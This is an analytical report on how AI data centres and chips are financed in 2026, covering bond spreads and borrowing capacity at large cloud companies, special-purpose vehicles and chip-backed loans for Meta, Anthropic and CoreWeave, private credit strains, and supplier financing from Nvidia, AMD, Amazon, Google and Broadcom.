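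Many funds also cap their holdings of any one company's debt. A $50 billion fund that may put at most 2% into any borrower can hold no more than $1 billion of Amazon bonds, whatever the yield. Loren Moran of Wellington Management says in KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* that some institutions are close to such caps once they include debt from data-centre vehicles that a technology company backs. The five companies' share of new American investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026. These caps help to explain why Alphabet has borrowed in euros, pounds, Swiss francs, yen and Canadian dollars, since each currency brings in some new buyers.

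Within those caps, a borrower can attract more orders by paying a new-issue concession, which is extra yield over its existing bonds. Bankers measure concessions and spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Alphabet had to offer investors a large concession when it sold $25 billion of bonds on 6 August. Initial spreads were up to 40 basis points above those on its existing bonds, according to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). Orders peaked at about $115 billion, which allowed the banks to cut the spread on the longest bond from 155 basis points to 130 (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). The final concession was presumably smaller. Alphabet also told investors that it now plans to sell bonds in the United States twice a year, which may reassure those who dislike surprise sales.

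By September, spreads on AI-related borrowers' bonds averaged about 115 basis points, against 78 for all investment-grade companies. Even Microsoft's existing bonds lost value in October. The spread on one due in 2057 widened by about 15 basis points, enough to lower the price of a bond that long by roughly 2%. In early November, AI-related borrowers paid an average concession of about 18 basis points on new bonds, up from an average of 8 since the start of 2025. Other companies paid less than 7.

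These concessions cost the borrowers little. On a $25 billion bond sale, a concession of 18 basis points costs $45 million a year, while Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, suggests in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that if companies expect AI to return 30% or more, they may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points. Concessions are therefore a better sign of how full investors' portfolios are than of what would make these companies stop building.

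### How much more they could borrow

A rough limit on further borrowing comes from a simple formula:

borrowing capacity = EBITDA × leverage the rating allows − existing debt − leases

Leverage is the ratio of debt to EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Leases count as debt because a company that has promised years of rent owes money much as a borrower does.

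Cash from operations can be used as a proxy for EBITDA, though it is usually lower because it is measured after tax and interest. For the large cloud companies, it was about $700 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, the sum of $62 billion of free cash flow and roughly $640 billion of capital expenditure. Oracle's earnings would add a little to this total.

Existing debt is harder to estimate because the published figures conflict. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) put the five companies' total at $350 billion in July, but Stanciuc had put Amazon's debt alone above $225 billion in June. Brill finds that the group has added $365 billion since the end of 2024, on top of what it already owed. The $350 billion figure must use a narrow definition of debt, so this estimate assumes $600 billion.

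Goldman counts $1.7 trillion of lease commitments at the five companies, of which more than 75% are for leases that have not started. That leaves at most $425 billion for leases already running. (Goldman counts a further $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments, which this estimate leaves out.)

The leverage that rating agencies accept at a given rating depends partly on how stable the business is. The table assumes that leverage of 1.5 is consistent with a strong AA rating, 2 with a weaker AA, and 2.5 to 3 with a single A.

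| Leverage | Room to borrow, counting leases already running | Room to borrow, counting all signed leases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $25 billion | None |
| 2 | $375 billion | None |
| 2.5 | $725 billion | None |
| 3 | $1,075 billion | None |

The last column understates borrowing capacity, because it counts leases on data centres that haven't opened and so bring in no earnings yet. But those leases will start over the next few years and use up borrowing capacity unless earnings rise with them. At leverage of 2, each extra $100 billion of EBITDA adds $200 billion of borrowing capacity.

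At leverage of 2, the companies could borrow about $375 billion more, close to the $360 billion of additional equipment needed to triple OpenAI's planned 2026 training budget. Increasing the budget tenfold would take about $1.6 trillion of additional equipment, more than any row of the table allows.

But the companies already plan to use much of this borrowing capacity. Goldman expects the five to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, some of which will replace older debt. Brill cites projections that their EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. Growth of 30% would add $210 billion to the earnings used here and, at leverage of 2, $420 billion to borrowing capacity. The companies could then carry out their existing plans without much damage to their ratings, but could borrow little more for a sudden jump in training budgets. If earnings stopped growing, they would use up the $375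 billion in about a year.

### Whether investors will keep buying

Ally Betancourt, head of US credit strategy at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, thinks worries about credit quality may be overblown because most of the borrowers have low leverage and rising earnings. Brill's figures support this so far, since EBITDA grew by $323 billion while debt grew by $365 billion. Goldman says most AI-related companies have high enough ratings to keep access to the market even after several downgrades.

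Brill is less confident about the pace of the build-out, which he argues depends partly on bond investors continuing to buy. Invesco is holding back some cash because he expects better prices later. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters that "investors are only able to digest so much, so fast." By early November 2026, American investment-grade bonds had returned just 0.1% more than government bonds that year, according to Goldman, which left investors with almost no reward for the extra risk.

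Both sides agree that the companies are unlikely to default, but they disagree about why spreads have widened. Russell Brownback of BlackRock blames supply and demand. If he is right, spreads should narrow once the companies borrow less. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks investors have become more worried about the companies themselves. He points out that the price of insurance against their default rose in September while the price for banks stayed steady. If Slok is right, fewer bond sales would not be enough to narrow spreads, and investors would want to see AI revenue first.

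The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, after elections that raised fears of limits on data centres. Investment-grade bond spreads rose by only 11 basis points during the wider sell-off in shares, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026), and Alphabet was selling bonds in two new currencies within a week. Investors were still willing to lend to the strongest companies at a slightly higher price. This supports Betancourt's view of current plans, under which the companies spread their borrowing over many months and several currencies. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if all five tried to double their borrowing at once, when holding limits would matter more than price.

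Such a surge would also affect other borrowers. Announcements of bond sales by these companies raised the yield on 10-year US government bonds by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America's summary of research by AMRO, an economic monitoring body for East and Southeast Asia.

Some companies are already turning to shareholders too. Oracle, the least creditworthy of the five, offered $10 billion of new shares alongside $10 billion of bonds in early November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B*). Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion more through share sales and other means. Shareholders may be harder to persuade than lenders. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, after the company missed revenue and earnings forecasts while more than doubling its capital expenditure.

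## Loans secured on chips, leases and data centres

The large cloud companies can sell bonds on the strength of their own earnings, but most AI developers can't. In spring 2026 Anthropic needed about a million Google chips and had no credit rating. Banks wouldn't lend it enough to buy them, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised by The Decoder. Instead, lenders provided $34.5 billion for the chips to AI XPV Platform, a separate company that leases them to Anthropic.

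Such a company, called a special-purpose vehicle, exists only to own particular assets and borrow against them. It has no other debts, so lenders need to judge only the assets, the lease and the tenant.

### The parties and the contracts

A sponsor, usually an investment firm, creates the vehicle and puts in some equity. The tenant signs a multi-year lease. Lenders then advance most of the money the vehicle needs to buy chips or pay builders. The rent covers running costs first, then interest and repayment, and the owners keep what is left. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the assets and sell them or find another tenant.

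Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl run some of the largest, mainly with money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. *The Wall Street Journal* expected private credit to supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that data centres would need from 2025 to 2028, according to *Louisiana Data Centers* by the campaign group Empower (2026).

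A vehicle may split its debt into layers. Senior lenders have first claim on the rent and the assets, so they accept lower interest. Junior lenders take the first losses and charge more.

Some leases can end before the debt does, and repayment then depends on what the assets are worth at that point. A residual value guarantee covers this risk. The guarantor promises that the assets will have a minimum value and makes up any shortfall:

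guarantee payment = guaranteed value − market value, up to an agreed cap

Lenders often finance chips with a delayed-draw loan. They commit the full sum at the start and pay it out in parts as equipment arrives, so the borrower doesn't pay full interest on idle money and the debt stays roughly in line with the collateral. But the money from an announced loan may take more than a year to reach suppliers, and lenders can usually withhold a payment if the borrower has broken the terms.

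### How large a loan the rent supports

Lenders work backwards from the lease:

largest loan = present value of contracted rent ÷ required coverage ratio

Present value is what future payments are worth today, given the loan's interest rate. For equal annual rent over n years at interest rate r:

present value = annual rent × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Lenders' margin of safety is the coverage ratio, which is the borrower's rent after running costs divided by what it owes in interest and repayment. A loan that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, took in August 2026 requires a ratio of at least 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The borrower must therefore earn at least $1.35 after running costs for every $1 it owes.

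Suppose a vehicle buys $10 billion of chips and leases them out for five years at $3 billion a year. At 7% interest, the rent has a present value of $12.3 billion. Dividing by 1.35 gives a maximum loan of $9.1 billion, so the owners must find $0.9 billion themselves.

The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions. Lenders who think the chips will earn rent for only three years ignore rent from the last two. For a weaker tenant, the table uses a coverage ratio of 1.75 and an interest rate 2.25 percentage points higher, which is the gap between two loans that CoreWeave took in 2026.

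| | Years of rent counted | Interest | Coverage ratio | Largest loan | Equity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 7% | 1.35 | $9.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Shorter chip life | 3 | 7% | 1.35 | $5.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Weaker tenant | 5 | 9.25% | 1.75 | $6.6 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Both | 3 | 9.25% | 1.75 | $4.3 billion | $5.7 billion |

The interest rate matters least. Raising it alone to 9.25% cuts the loan only from $9.1 billion to $8.6 billion. Lenders' views of the chips and the tenant matter far more, especially for the equity needed. Tripling OpenAI's planned 2026 training budget would take about $360 billion of extra equipment. The owners would need $32 billion of equity on the terms in the top row, roughly what a large private round raises, and over $200 billion on the terms in the bottom row.

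### Meta's Louisiana data centre

Meta financed its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl and 20% by Meta, although it could have sold ordinary bonds instead. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment at about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, part of it borrowed, and Meta received about $3 billion for land and work already done.

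On 16 October 2025 the vehicle sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% interest and mature in May 2049. Investors also put in about $2.5 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025). The fund manager PIMCO was the most prominent buyer of the bonds, and BlackRock took more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Only S&P rated the bonds, giving them an A+, and Empower considers a single rating unusual for such a large sale.

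Meta's lease lasts only four years at a time, whereas leases to large technology companies typically run for at least ten, according to Bisnow. An investor writing as findvalue23 in *Study* describes five four-year periods starting in June 2029, which together last until the bonds fall due. Meta could therefore leave in 2033. At the bonds' interest rate, four years of equal payments would support less than a third as much debt as twenty years would.

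Meta's residual value guarantee fills most of this gap. It covers the first 16 years of operation, which include all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew. If Meta leaves and certain conditions hold, it pays the vehicle a capped sum based on the value of the campus at the time. Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget, according to findvalue23, and owes full rent even if the work runs late, though it gets credit for the delay later.

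Bond investors are therefore relying mostly on Meta's credit, even though the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported on 5 September that the guarantee had set off a bidding war among lenders. The bonds were sold on 16 October. Bond issuers normally receive all the cash at issue, so the vehicle would have received the full $27.3 billion long before it could spend it.

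### Google's chips for Anthropic

Anthropic was a much riskier tenant than Meta, and chips lose value faster than buildings. Apollo and Blackstone dealt with both problems by bringing in Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google and profits when Anthropic uses more of them.

Apollo's lending arm, Atlas SP Partners, formed AI XPV Platform, according to The Paypers. The vehicle's debt covers nearly the whole cost of the chips, so there is very little equity to absorb losses before the lenders do. Epoch AI describes three layers:

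| Layer | Size | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full debt outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would receive all of it, and Broadcom would pay the $15 billion they were still owed. The junior lenders would get nothing. Broadcom's liability is capped at $29 billion, so the senior lenders would lose about $1 billion if the chips were worthless.

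The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as the maximum value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 lenders also get repaid first. The support therefore saves at most $825 million a year on $30 billion of debt. It probably did more to increase the size of the loan than to lower its interest rate, since only $4.5 billion came from lenders willing to lend without it.

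The last stage of fundraising was quick. On 29 May 2026, Apollo and Blackstone were bringing in more investors, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). Smalera's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) noted no public confirmation that the deal had closed as of the evening of 3 June. By 9 June, Apollo's lawyers at Paul, Weiss were describing it in *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV Platform* (2026) as the largest private financing ever. Those 11 days do not include the earlier negotiation of the lease and the guarantee.

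Lenders are paying out the money much more slowly. If they pay out the expected $24 billion evenly between August 2026 and summer 2027, they would have paid out about $8 billion by early December 2026.

The partners want to repeat the deal until the platform supports more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that would take about $700 billion. Lenders have so far committed about a twentieth of that amount.

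The buildings for Anthropic's chips have separate loans, and a strong guarantor doesn't remove all the risk for lenders. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, which is under construction, $3.2 billion of debt carries a 7.75% interest rate even though Google backs the rent. Epoch AI suggests that the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

### CoreWeave's chip-backed loans

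CoreWeave took a series of loans in 2026, each tied to particular customers. It closed the largest, for $8.5 billion, on 31 March. Blackstone was the anchor lender, and the banks MUFG and Morgan Stanley arranged it, according to Converge Digest. The loan runs for six years, at either a fixed rate of about 5.9% or 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending between financial firms. Moody's rated it A3, making it the first investment-grade loan secured on AI chips, Latham & Watkins (2026) reported.

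CoreWeave's own credit is much weaker than that. Lenders relied on contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). If Meta pays evenly over six years, those contracts have a present value of about $15.6 billion, or 1.8 times the loan. The true coverage is lower because CoreWeave must spend some of that money on power, buildings and staff.

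CoreWeave then borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers that lack investment-grade ratings. It paid 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, double the margin on the Meta-backed loan, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*.

The $2.6 billion August loan moved further from the usual structure. It lasts about five years, while the customer contracts backing it average only three. Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave, presents this as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for chips. But CoreWeave had to guarantee the loan itself and pay a higher interest margin.

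CoreWeave's total debt was $46.9 billion at the end of September. According to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company would owe $41.6 billion of it even if the collateral fell short. The remaining $5.3 billion is non-recourse, meaning the lenders can claim only the collateral. CoreWeave describes the $8.5 billion loan as non-recourse, so it could have drawn at most about $5.3 billion of that loan by the end of September.

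| | Meta's data centre | Anthropic's chips | CoreWeave's largest loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $27.3 billion | $34.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Main lenders | PIMCO, BlackRock | Apollo, Blackstone, banks | Blackstone, banks |
| Term | Nearly 24 years | Five-year lease | Six years |
| Interest | 6.58% | 5.75% on the largest layer | About 5.9%, or SOFR plus 2.25 points |
| Time to close | At least 41 days | About 11 days for the last stage | — |
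| Drawn | Probably all, at issue | About $8 billion by December 2026 (estimate) | At most $5.3 billion by September 2026 |
| Main protection | Meta's rent and guarantee | Anthropic's rent, Broadcom's guarantee | Meta's contracts |

### How long chips keep their value

A lender can lose money if the tenant defaults when the chips are worth less than the remaining debt. With equal payments each year, the borrower in the worked example still owes $5.8 billion of the $9.1 billion loan after two years. If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, they are then worth $6.4 billion, and selling them would cover the debt. If they lose 40% a year, they are worth $3.6 billion, and selling them would leave the lender $2.2 billion short.

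CoreWeave's managers said that Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, introduced in 2020 and 2022, rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. This is the best evidence against the pessimists' argument that older chips soon become uneconomic to run because each new generation does so much more work per dollar and per watt.

This is good evidence that chips can physically last and find customers for five years or more, but weaker evidence about their resale value in a slump. Global Data Center Hub points out that part of CoreWeave's pricing reflects scarcity, which will end when supply catches up. A large default would probably happen once it has, with many lenders trying to sell similar chips at once. Lenders can reasonably assume a five-year life for a chip on a firm lease, but should assume a shorter one if they may have to find a new tenant.

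Of the three cases, CoreWeave's August loan depends most on this judgement. The average contract behind it ends after three years, when a five-year loan at 7% with equal payments would still have about 44% of the debt outstanding.

### Tenants and guarantors under strain

A lender relying on a lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on new investors to cover their computing bills, so lenders to their landlords are also exposed to the market for AI shares. CoreWeave says its first $2.6 billion loan, in July 2025, paid for equipment to serve OpenAI. OpenAI later had trouble filling its funding round in autumn 2026. Anthropic's position improved that November, when its listing raised $117.6 billion.

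Guarantees help less if the guarantor and the tenant get into trouble together. In late October the cost of insuring the debts of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default jumped to levels more common for borrowers rated below investment grade, according to 金融界. Broadcom sells chips to the industry it is guaranteeing, so a slump that stopped Anthropic paying would also hurt Broadcom's sales. Its guarantee is worth most if Anthropic fails alone, perhaps because it lost customers to a rival.

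CoreWeave's bonds yielded 9.675% when it issued them in June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By mid-October some of its bonds yielded 15% to 16%, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's finance chief said in November that the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027.

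CoreWeave could still borrow against a good contract. Ehsan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that banks were preparing another Meta-backed loan in late November. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what CoreWeave's bonds paid but more than a percentage point above the fixed rate on its March loan. By the sizing formula, a rate increase of that size shrinks a five-year loan by only about 4%.

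### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Many private credit funds let investors withdraw some of their money every few months, but the funds' loans run for years and are hard to sell. A fund facing heavy withdrawals has to limit them, sell assets or stop making new loans. In early 2026 Blue Owl sold $1.4 billion of assets to repay investors who wanted to leave some of its funds, according to Empower. Empower warns that trouble at Blue Owl could destabilise the financing of Hyperion and other sites.

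The danger to Hyperion looks smaller than that, because its bondholders cannot demand repayment at will before 2049. Withdrawals are a bigger threat to deals that haven't closed yet. They could also matter for delayed-draw loans, where the borrower relies on lenders having cash a year or more after signing.

Lenders also risk concentrating too much of their portfolios in AI infrastructure. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could finance roughly $1 trillion of it, but says lenders should limit their exposure before the build-out speeds up further.

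### Deals that changed in 2026

Lenders became much more selective in the second half of the year. Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. June was an unusually strong month that included the Anthropic deal, so the 80% fall overstates the change in lenders' appetite. Several borrowers still had to accept worse terms or less money:

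| Borrower | What happened |
|---|---|
| CleanSpark, building a data centre for Meta | Sold $2.3 billion of bonds in September at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with a 7.875% coupon and a promise to repay in stages |
| Volta, with an Anthropic-backed project in Norway | Marketed $5 billion of debt in October with high interest and a provision tied to credit ratings |
| Nebius, which rents out AI computing | Dropped a planned bond in October and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup |
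| QTS, Blackstone's data-centre company | Cut a debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million in November |

CleanSpark's bond is the most telling example because it sold at a discount even with Meta's name on the lease. 华尔街见闻's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), relaying The Information, reports that all four risky data-centre bonds sold between July and early autumn went at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) also interprets Volta's terms as a sign of nervousness among lenders.

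QTS could have raised more by offering investors a higher return. Blackstone preferred a smaller sale at the price it wanted, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). But some investors couldn't buy much at any price, because QTS had already borrowed from them several times.

By 9 November some banks were reluctant to finance new deals, even those supported by Anthropic or Google, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that "debt investors' books have become full". If so, some of the pressure may ease in the new year, when lenders set new limits.

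Lenders on existing deals say their contracts protect them. Oracle tested this in early autumn at a New Mexico site with an $18 billion loan, when it sent the developer, a Blue Owl company, a force majeure notice over delays in getting power. Such a notice claims that events beyond a party's control excuse or postpone its duties. People close to the loan told The Information that Oracle must pay rent even if the site never gets power.

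They may well be right about the contract, and a lease this strict would shift the risk of delay from lenders to Oracle. But it would not protect lenders if Oracle ran out of money, and a long dispute could hold up payments. Lenders don't seem fully reassured. One banker expected some banks to seek stronger terms after the notice, and Reuters found that lenders were checking when large tenants can reduce or end their commitments.

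Builders were mostly willing to pay the higher borrowing costs. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife, described them as racing to get capacity running, with the cost of finance a secondary concern. There is a limit to what they can pay, because a project that earns 12% makes almost no profit if its debt costs nearly as much.

The number of willing lenders is a tighter limit on a sudden jump in training budgets. On the terms in the starting case, tripling OpenAI's planned budget would require about $330 billion in loans. That equals all AI debt issuance for about three months at June's pace, or 14 months at September's.

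## Money from chip makers and cloud providers

Banks and credit funds became choosier in late 2026, but chip makers and cloud providers have an added reason to finance AI developers because they profit when developers buy more computing. This is supplier financing, in which a seller gives its own customer investment, credit or guarantees. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round, or about two-thirds.

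### Five ways to finance a customer

A supplier can help a customer buy in several ways. Some involve a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price.

| Form | What the supplier pays at the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the customer's shares | The full price, in cash | Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI |
| Giving the customer shares or warrants | No cash, but its own shareholders face dilution | AMD's warrant for OpenAI |
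| Opening a credit facility | Nothing until the customer draws on it | Amazon's facility for Anthropic |
| Guaranteeing a debt or an asset's value | Nothing unless the customer defaults | Nvidia's guarantee for data centres in Ohio |
| Deferring payment | The cost of making the equipment | Broadcom's notes for Anthropic |

Only a share purchase gives the customer cash straight away, though headlines often add all five together.

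Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of new OpenAI shares. OpenAI spends the dollar on renting computing power from a cloud provider, and the provider spends it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia gets its dollar back as revenue and still owns the shares. If its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) is 70%, close to its level in recent years, it pays 30 cents to its suppliers and keeps 70 cents.

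Borrowing can bring the money Nvidia invests in OpenAI back to Nvidia sooner. On typical terms for a chip-backed loan, a five-year lease at $1 a year supports about $3 of debt, so the cloud provider can spend $3 with Nvidia once OpenAI signs the lease. But a $1 investment from Nvidia covers only the first year's rent, and OpenAI has to find the other $4 elsewhere.

### Nvidia's letter to OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Such a letter usually doesn't oblige either company to pay. Nvidia would invest as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, starting in the second half of 2026. According to NeoFeed, Nvidia planned to make ten payments of $10 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each payment would have covered about a quarter of the cost of a gigawatt.

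The companies never signed a final contract. On 2 December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the deal was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* described it as frozen. On 1 February Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026).

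By 20 February, Nvidia and OpenAI had replaced their $100 billion plan with a $30 billion share purchase, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). The headline sum had fallen by 70% in five months, but the timing was better for OpenAI, which would have had to deploy three gigawatts to collect $30 billion under the original plan.

In July 2026, Nvidia and OpenAI discussed $250 billion of support for data centres in Ohio and another $350 billion of chip financing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). On 17 August, Nvidia signed a much smaller deal, which guarantees the value of the completed data centres up to $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

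SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to lease the site to another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell it. Nvidia pays only the shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. In return for this backing, Nvidia gets a stake in SB Energy and becomes the only chip supplier for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

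Like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips, this one provides no money for construction and only makes lenders more willing to supply it.

### AMD's warrant

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI chips, offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips, starting with the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last stage.

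At $600 each, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or 42% of the $228 billion that six gigawatts would cost at $38 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI would have to sell the shares or borrow against them to raise cash, so the money would come from outside investors. Issuing the shares would dilute AMD's other shareholders.

This could add substantial funding to the build-out, but it would arrive too late to pay for the first gigawatt. If AI shares fell sharply, OpenAI might never earn the later stages.

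Anthropic appears to have a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found a warrant worth about $1.1 billion from an Anthropic lessor that is unnamed in the filings.

### What Anthropic's suppliers promised

Forlini reported that Anthropic's stock market filing revealed potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The $77 billion total means little because the terms differ so much between the three companies.

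Amazon's $15 billion is the unspent part of a larger commitment. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon then used $5 billion of the $20 billion to buy shares in Anthropic's Series H round. By the end of June it had invested $18 billion in total, including $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

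Anthropic can draw on the rest as Amazon delivers computing. Cape Fear Advisors cites Amazon's quarterly report for the terms in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Before the listing, Anthropic would have issued convertible notes for the cash. It would now issue ordinary shares, so the credit facility works more like an advance order for stock. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. The money can help Anthropic pay for new capacity, but a delay in building that capacity would delay the money too.

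Google's terms depend more on Anthropic's success. In April, Google promised $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if milestones are met (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, which are redacted in the public copies of the contracts. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and any purchase would reduce the amount it still had to provide. That option probably explains why Nolan gives a figure of $30 billion and Forlini gives $20 billion.

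Broadcom's $42 billion lets Anthropic defer rent on leased chips. An Anthropic subsidiary will owe Broadcom the rent every quarter, and Anthropic can pay it with notes that promise payment later. Under the contract, Broadcom will never pay out any of the $42 billion in cash. Interest on the notes compounds quarterly at 9%, or at 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

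Even the lower rate is above the 8.5% that junior lenders charge the vehicle that already leases Google chips to Anthropic, so Anthropic would have good reason to use cheaper money first.

Broadcom's notes, worth up to $42 billion, could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion in rent under Anthropic Direct, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in a partner to provide the financing. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before its listing. Some defaults would make much of the remaining rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes, so Anthropic could lose this credit when it most needed it.

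Broadcom would still have to pay to make the chips while it waited for the rent. According to Tom's Hardware, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom's AI revenue from Anthropic would reach $42 billion in 2027. The notes could therefore defer roughly a year of those sales.

Seven companies bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares in a separate sale alongside its listing, supplying 22% of the money it raised that day. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Anthropic. The shares carry no votes, but they generally become ordinary voting shares if the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

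Anthropic published only a combined total for the seven buyers. Up to $10 billion of it may have come from Google's option. If so, Google had already promised that money and paid it early.

Of the $77 billion in potential financing, at most $35 billion can arrive as cash, and all of that is conditional. Anthropic's commitments to its cloud providers are larger and firmer. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the next decade whether or not it uses the computing capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The providers must deliver the capacity first, and Anthropic can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver.

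### How much of it is new money

Supplier financing adds to the total funds available only if it comes from the supplier's earlier profits or from outside borrowing. Otherwise it works like a discount on the supplier's own products.

Suppose a chip maker with a 70% gross margin sells a developer $100 million of chips, which cost $30 million to make. It also invests part of the sale price in the developer's shares. The table excludes tax and the chip maker's other costs.

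| Chip maker invests | Developer needs from elsewhere | Chip maker's cash after making the chips | New money from the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $70 million | $0 |
| $40 million | $60 million | $30 million | $0 |
| $70 million | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| $90 million | $10 million | −$20 million | $20 million |

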